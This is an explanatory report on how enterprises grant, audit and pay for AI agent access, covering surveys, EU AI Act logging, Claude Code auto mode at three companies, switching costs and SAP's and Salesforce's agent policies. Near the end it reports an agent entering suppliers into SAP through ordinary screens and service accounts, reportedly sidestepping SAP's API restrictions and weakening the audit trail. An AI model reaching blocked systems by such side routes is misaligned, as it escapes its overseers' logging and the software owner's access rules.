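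*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a second, larger survey, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. If everyone answered both questions, at least 21% had removed some approvals without being able to see and audit everything their agents do.

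The wording of the question made a large difference. When respondents were asked whether they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, 84% said yes. A security chief who says yes may be thinking of a dashboard that lists agents and connections, which is useful but would not show who closed ticket 4417.

Neither survey checked anyone's logs, so the results show what managers believe about their own systems. The 46% figure comes from only 202 respondents and could be off by about seven percentage points even if the sample were random. Cequence benefits from alarming results, and the comments in Zorz's article come from a vice-president of Illumio, which sells tools for containing attacks. Still, many respondents admitted a weakness in their own organisation, which they had little reason to invent.

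A company can test its audit trail in an afternoon by picking an action that an agent took three weeks ago and asking the security team to find out who requested it, what the agent read, who approved it and what changed. Any question the team can't answer points to a field missing from the audit trail.

### Where the law requires logs

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Both the provider and the company using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness would count as high-risk, but one that closes furniture tickets normally would not.

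As originally passed, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into those products. Companies should check which dates are in force before planning around them. Article 50, which Otsuka and colleagues list as taking effect in August 2026, covers transparency towards people who encounter AI and does not require a log of an agent's actions.

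Six months is at least 181 days, so a company that relied on a 180-day default for a high-risk system would fall just short. It would have to extend the retention period or export the records.

In the United States, HIPAA requires healthcare organisations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. When a customer uses Anthropic's HIPAA configuration, Anthropic keeps transcripts from employees' computers for at most 30 days. A hospital that wants to investigate an agent's work from two months ago must already have exported the transcript.

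## Company roll-outs and buyer surveys: how approval shapes adoption

Reviews, consents and approval prompts take time, and a company that has gone through them for one agent product may not want to repeat them for another. It could then keep using the first product even after a better one appears. Companies seldom publish how they chose an agent, so this is hard to check, but some have described how they use one.

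### Three companies that use Claude Code

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on Anthropic's blog, profiles three customers. One of them, the healthcare technology company Garner Health, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees in February 2026. It connected the agent to its core systems, including Salesforce for customer records, Zendesk for support tickets and Snowflake for stored data. Its engineers first relied on lists of approved commands that they maintained by hand, but most now use auto mode in every session. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering, has configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. Garner also records what its agents do and has standardised its engineers' workflows. Magnussen thinks it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without such records.

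Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, routes its agents' MCP traffic through a proxy. Before auto mode evaluates a call, the proxy restricts which tools the agent can use and inspects prompts. One employee's agent runs unattended, compiling daily notes from GitHub, Slack and the ticket tracker Jira. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer, switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. According to an analysis by Gusto's AI developer tools team, auto mode had blocked something in roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May. The analysis doesn't include how many of those blocks were correct.

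At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, the agents mostly work on code and the tests that evaluate the driving software. Engineers use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as ones that delete whole folders. Kai Zhou, a software engineer there, once started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three proposed code changes by morning. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code on Zhou's behalf, Zhou reads each review before it goes out.

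Nuro is also the clearest case of approval causing delays. Its engineers hated the constant prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous for security and legal reasons. Zhou began building a substitute in which a small model approved about 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person in Slack. He dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode.

All three companies were already using Claude Code when auto mode came out, and at Nuro it was the most popular coding agent by March. So the prompts did not prevent adoption, but they limited how much work employees could leave to the agent. The accounts omit how long the original product reviews took and which rivals the companies considered, so they can't show whether approval affected the choice of product. None of the companies reports a serious failure, which is unsurprising because Anthropic picked them to promote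 auto mode.

An independent account of a company that refused or delayed an agent would add balance, but companies have little reason to publicise such decisions. The consultancy Deloitte describes a fairly similar case, though it concerns a delayed cloud migration. The technology chief of a large agricultural chemicals company kept six business systems on the company's own premises because moving them to the cloud would have changed the terms on data ownership and maintenance. Keeping them there also gave the company time to plan for AI. Deloitte doesn't mention a security review or a particular agent.

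### Why the first approved product may have an advantage

Suppose the furniture retailer finds a better office assistant. The current assistant is already connected to five business systems, so the retailer would have to repeat several pieces of work to replace it.

| What the retailer has to redo | Kind of cost | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Review the new product | Access approval | Security evidence the vendor has already prepared for other customers |
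| Connect it to five systems | Access approval | One administrator's decision per system, if the product and the tools support it |
| Choose which actions need a yes | Access approval | A proxy that applies the same rules to any agent |
| Rewrite prompts and instructions | Tuned work | Instructions in ordinary language, with few tricks specific to one model |
| Test the agent's answers | Tuned work | A set of test cases that belongs to the retailer |

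The current assistant needs none of this work, so it can be the sensible choice even if it is somewhat worse than its rival. Its vendor can also add a feature that the retailer would otherwise have bought from a start-up. The retailer should still review the feature, but that takes less work than assessing an unknown company.

The advantage is greater for a vendor that already runs the business systems. A company that keeps its documents and email with Microsoft can use Copilot without giving another supplier access to them. "Incumbent" can therefore mean either the first agent a company approved or its established software supplier, and the two may be competitors.

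Shared standards can reduce the repeated work. Salesforce (2026) explains that its MCP servers let outside agents such as Claude query and modify customer records. If the retailer's new assistant used the same server as the old one, the security team could reuse its review of the connector. But a standard helps little if few agent products support it, as is still the case with EMA.

A neutral access layer could also help. Gusto's proxy would presumably keep its rules if Gusto switched to another agent. Sri Lanka Telecom has built a gateway that lets it change models and providers with little effect on its applications, as its head of AI explains in the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*. The two layers solve different problems, because a gateway between applications and models does not control which customer records a new agent may open.

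The other reply is that quality matters more, and that a company will accept a few weeks of review to get an agent that can do work the old one can't. This seems right for large differences in quality and less so for small ones. But employees have to try a rival to learn that it is better. In an earlier survey by the investment firm a16z, developers' willingness to recommend Microsoft's Copilot fell by 48 points after they had tried Cursor, a competing coding tool. A slow review could keep a company satisfied with its current product by preventing that comparison.

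### Do companies switch?

a16z's 2026 survey contains evidence for both sides. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, report the answers of 100 executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. The sample was not random and may over-represent companies that are advanced in AI. a16z is also an investor in OpenAI.

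In that survey, 65% preferred established suppliers when they had the option, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement. These reasons are similar to the approval argument, but they favour companies like Microsoft more than the first AI start-up to arrive. Wang and colleagues also write that switching costs are rising, but they give no figure. Their example is companies that keep older OpenAI models because those work well enough.

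However, large companies can evidently learn to trust new suppliers within two years. Of the companies surveyed, 81% used three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year before. Anthropic came to many of these companies later than OpenAI, but 44% of them were using it in production. About 80% of respondents were comfortable with models hosted directly by the AI labs, up from about 40% in March 2024.

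The 81% figure is weaker evidence of easy switching than it appears, because it counts models, including those still in testing. Some coding agents offer models from several suppliers, so a company could use three model families after reviewing one product. A model in testing may also have no access to business data. So the figure doesn't measure how many companies have given a second or third agent access to their customer records.

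Using several suppliers also doesn't mean a company can replace one of them. IBM surveyed 1,000 senior executives, mainly at large organisations, between February and April 2026, and 73% had two or more AI vendors. Fragmentation within the organisation ranked first among the reasons, and deliberate strategy ranked last. In many companies, different departments seem to have simply bought different products.

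In the same survey, 71% expected difficulty if they had to switch their main AI vendor or model today. Many were presumably guessing, since only 9% claimed an excellent understanding of what their AI systems depend on. But 75% of the executives who had switched or tried to in the past two years found it difficult, which makes the guess more credible. Moving core AI systems to another vendor would take at least six months, according to 56% of respondents. IBM benefits from worries about lock-in because it sells systems to companies that want more control over their AI, and the study recommends such systems.

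### Approval or tuned prompts?

None of these figures separates the cost of access approval from the cost of adapting prompts and workflows. The IBM Institute for Business Value attributes the difficulty of switching to data portability, model re-validation, compliance requirements and technical lock-in, but doesn't say how much each contributes. A new security review might count as compliance, and rewriting prompts as re-validation or technical lock-in.

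a16z's previous survey was more specific about the cause. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, quote a technology leader whose company had tuned all its prompts for OpenAI's models, with pages of instructions for each agent. Checking the agents' quality was hard too, so changing models would take a lot of engineering time. Other companies worried that a change to one step would upset the steps after it. Prompts were at least easier to move than fine-tuned models, which a company has trained further for its own purposes.

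None of this concerns permission. But the survey asked about changing *models*, and a company can often switch the model behind an agent it has already approved without changing the connectors. Access approval would matter more to a company that replaced the whole agent product, so the survey can't show that approval is unimportant in that case.

The survey contains a hint that approval affects what companies buy. Companies were increasingly buying finished AI applications instead of building their own, except in regulated or high-risk industries such as healthcare, where privacy and compliance mattered more. Garner Health, a healthcare company, still rolled out an outside product widely, but it is one example and Anthropic chose it.

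A better survey would ask companies that had replaced an agent how many working days they spent on the security review, on connecting systems, and on rewriting and testing prompts. The approval argument is plausible, but without such figures nobody knows how large the effect is. Approval probably matters more when a company is deciding which products to try than after it has built workflows around an agent, when tuned prompts probably do more to keep that agent in place.

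### How much access companies have granted

An approved agent's advantage also depends on how much access it has. If the retailer's assistant only drafts internal notes, a rival would need little new approval to replace it. Many companies still seem to be near that stage. Gherini and Schmidt (2026) surveyed more than 100 business and engineering leaders from the networks of their investment firm, Sierra Ventures, for *How Are CXOs Actually Using AI in 2026?*. Of the engineering teams, 97% had deployed agents in some form, but 43% limited agents to low-risk work, 33% required human approval, and only 20% allowed broad autonomy.

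These teams trusted agents most where they could measure the result and reverse it, as in software development. Nobody ranked customer-facing work as the best use. Most of these companies may therefore not yet have faced the hardest approvals, which are for agents that write to customers or change customer records. Sierra invests in young technology companies and drew its sample from its own contacts, so other businesses may be even more cautious.

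The same survey offers some support for the claim that quality matters, at least to the people who use the tools. Of the engineering teams, 93% used Claude Code and 70% used Cursor. Among senior executives, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot led at 74%, with Claude Code at 53%. Gherini and Schmidt attribute Copilot's lead largely to existing agreements with Microsoft. Engineers may choose what works best while companies buy what their contracts already cover, though the two groups may also come from different companies.

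When Sierra asked executives for the biggest barrier to adoption, 73% chose organisational mindset, far ahead of security, cost or technology. In Okta's *Survey* (2026) of 150 IT and security decision-makers, 69% said that security concerns were slowing the adoption of agents. Both results can be true, because security can slow a project without being its biggest obstacle, and Okta surveyed people responsible for it. Sierra's "mindset" category also seems to include a reluctance to trust systems that behave unpredictably, which a security team might call a security concern.

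About 95% of Okta's respondents said that a shared standard such as Cross App Access, the protocol behind EMA, would raise their confidence in deploying AI. But Okta introduced that protocol and commissioned the survey, and buyers can agree that a safer connection would be reassuring without committing to anything. The answers on renewals are more informative. When renewing business software, 98% would take agent controls into account, but only 17% called them a significant requirement. A ticket tracker with poor controls might therefore lose a few customers and annoy many others. The question was about the software that agents connect to, so it doesn't show which agents these buyers would choose.

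### When the software's owner must agree too

Even after a company approves an agent, the vendor of its business software may restrict the agent or charge for its use. Vendors have usually charged a fee for each human user, but one agent can do the work of many users. The Information's *Can AI Tollgates Become the New SaaS Model?* describes software companies trying to defend their income from these fees.

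SAP, whose software runs accounting and purchasing at many large companies, took one of the strictest approaches with the new API policy it issued in April 2026. Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't* describes the policy as a ban on outside agents using SAP's APIs. Thomas Saueressig, SAP's chief customer officer, told Techzine that agents had to go through Joule, SAP's own AI assistant. ASUG, a group for SAP's customers, lists more routes, including an MCP gateway and a separate service for extracting data. The route matters to a company choosing an agent because an MCP gateway could let an outside product do the work itself, while Joule puts SAP's agent in between.

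The policy angered some customers and analysts. DSAG's *New SAP API Policy*, a statement by the German-speaking users' group, calls the uncertainty over the contract terms unacceptable. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* urges technology chiefs to push back.

SAP's reasons are partly convincing. Its chief executive, Christian Klein, says SAP has to slow down an API when millions of calls arrive, according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*. Agents can certainly produce that much traffic. But a speed limit would protect the system whoever made the agent, so traffic alone doesn't explain why an outside agent should have to work through Joule. SAP (2026) denies that it wants to close its ecosystem. In October its technology chief, Philipp Herzig, promised outside agents "full interoperability" through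 SAP's agent gateway, as Tredger (2026) reports in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*. Herzig also said customers see no need to build their own agents where SAP provides one, which is roughly what SAP's critics expect the policy to encourage.

The price of the approved route is also uncertain. SAP made its tool for building agents free until 31 December 2026 and did not charge for connecting agents to one another. When *AI promise meets lock-in reality* (Wright, 2026) described the offer in June, SAP had not disclosed what heavy use of the gateway would cost in 2027. A company that chose SAP's tools because they were free could face a bill after building its workflows around them.

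Salesforce has kept its systems open to outside agents but is starting to charge for some of them. It planned to make companies register outside agents, which The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* describes as a step towards fees. Registration could also improve customers' audit trails, because Salesforce could then name the outside agent in its log. In December, LeMagIT's *Monétisation des agents IA et des serveurs MCP* (2026) reported that Salesforce now distinguishes between agents for business users and more autonomous agents that work for the company as a whole. The autonomous agents use paid credits when they go through Salesforce's MCP server, even though MCP is an open standard that can make the connection technically simple.

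Other software companies are also restricting AI tools' access to their data or planning to charge for it. Bratton's *ServiceNow Is Putting Up a New Tollgate for AI Agents* reports that ServiceNow has joined HubSpot and Workday in planning to charge for agents that use data in their applications. Slack, which Salesforce owns, tightened its data terms in 2025 and stopped outside AI tools such as the search product Glean from indexing messages, according to CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI*.

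Restrictions can push agents toward workarounds that are harder to audit. At a Salesforce conference in the autumn, an agent entered suppliers into an SAP system on its own. Monitor's *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026) reports a dispute over whether this broke SAP's policy. Salesforce argued that the agent had used the ordinary screens through service accounts, which belong to software instead of a person, and had never called the protected APIs. Some experts thought this clearly breached the spirit of the policy, while others considered it a grey area. The workaround could leave a gap in the customer's audit trail, because SAP's log might show only the service account.

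### How access charges affect the choice

Suppose half of the 400 daily steps taken by the retailer's customer service agent involve customer records, and the owner of the records system charges outside agents five cents a call, a price invented for this example. The fee would add $10 a day, or $3,650 a year. If the owner's own agent pays no such fee, an outside agent has to be worth at least that much more to the retailer. The retailer would also need to approve the outside agent as a new supplier, which is another reason to choose the owner's agent.

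Access charges and the work of approving a new agent protect different companies. An access charge falls on every outside agent, including one the retailer approved years ago. It favours SAP's Joule over Claude, for example, but gives Claude no advantage over a newer rival. The approval work also protects Claude once a company has approved it. A company that finds Claude hard to replace today might still drop it for the software owner's agent if access charges rise.

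An executive at an aerospace and defence company told Deloitte that it would buy agents directly from the suppliers of its core software rather than from AI labs. Deloitte points out that this doesn't remove the fee for access to the supplier's systems, because the supplier can include it in the price of its own agent. A company that runs its own agents on top of those systems keeps more control but pays for access as a visible charge.

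Regulators may limit how much software owners can restrict access by rival AI products. In May, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, including how well rival AI products can connect to it. The authority must announce the result by February 2027.

Customers can also protect themselves through their contracts. Deloitte found that some agreements from before the AI boom give customers unrestricted use of their data and broad access to APIs, rights they could lose by signing a new version. One global resources company called such an agreement "worth its weight in platinum". Security teams rarely negotiate these contracts, so anyone reviewing a product should ask the purchasing department whether the company's agents may use the data, how they may access it and at what price.
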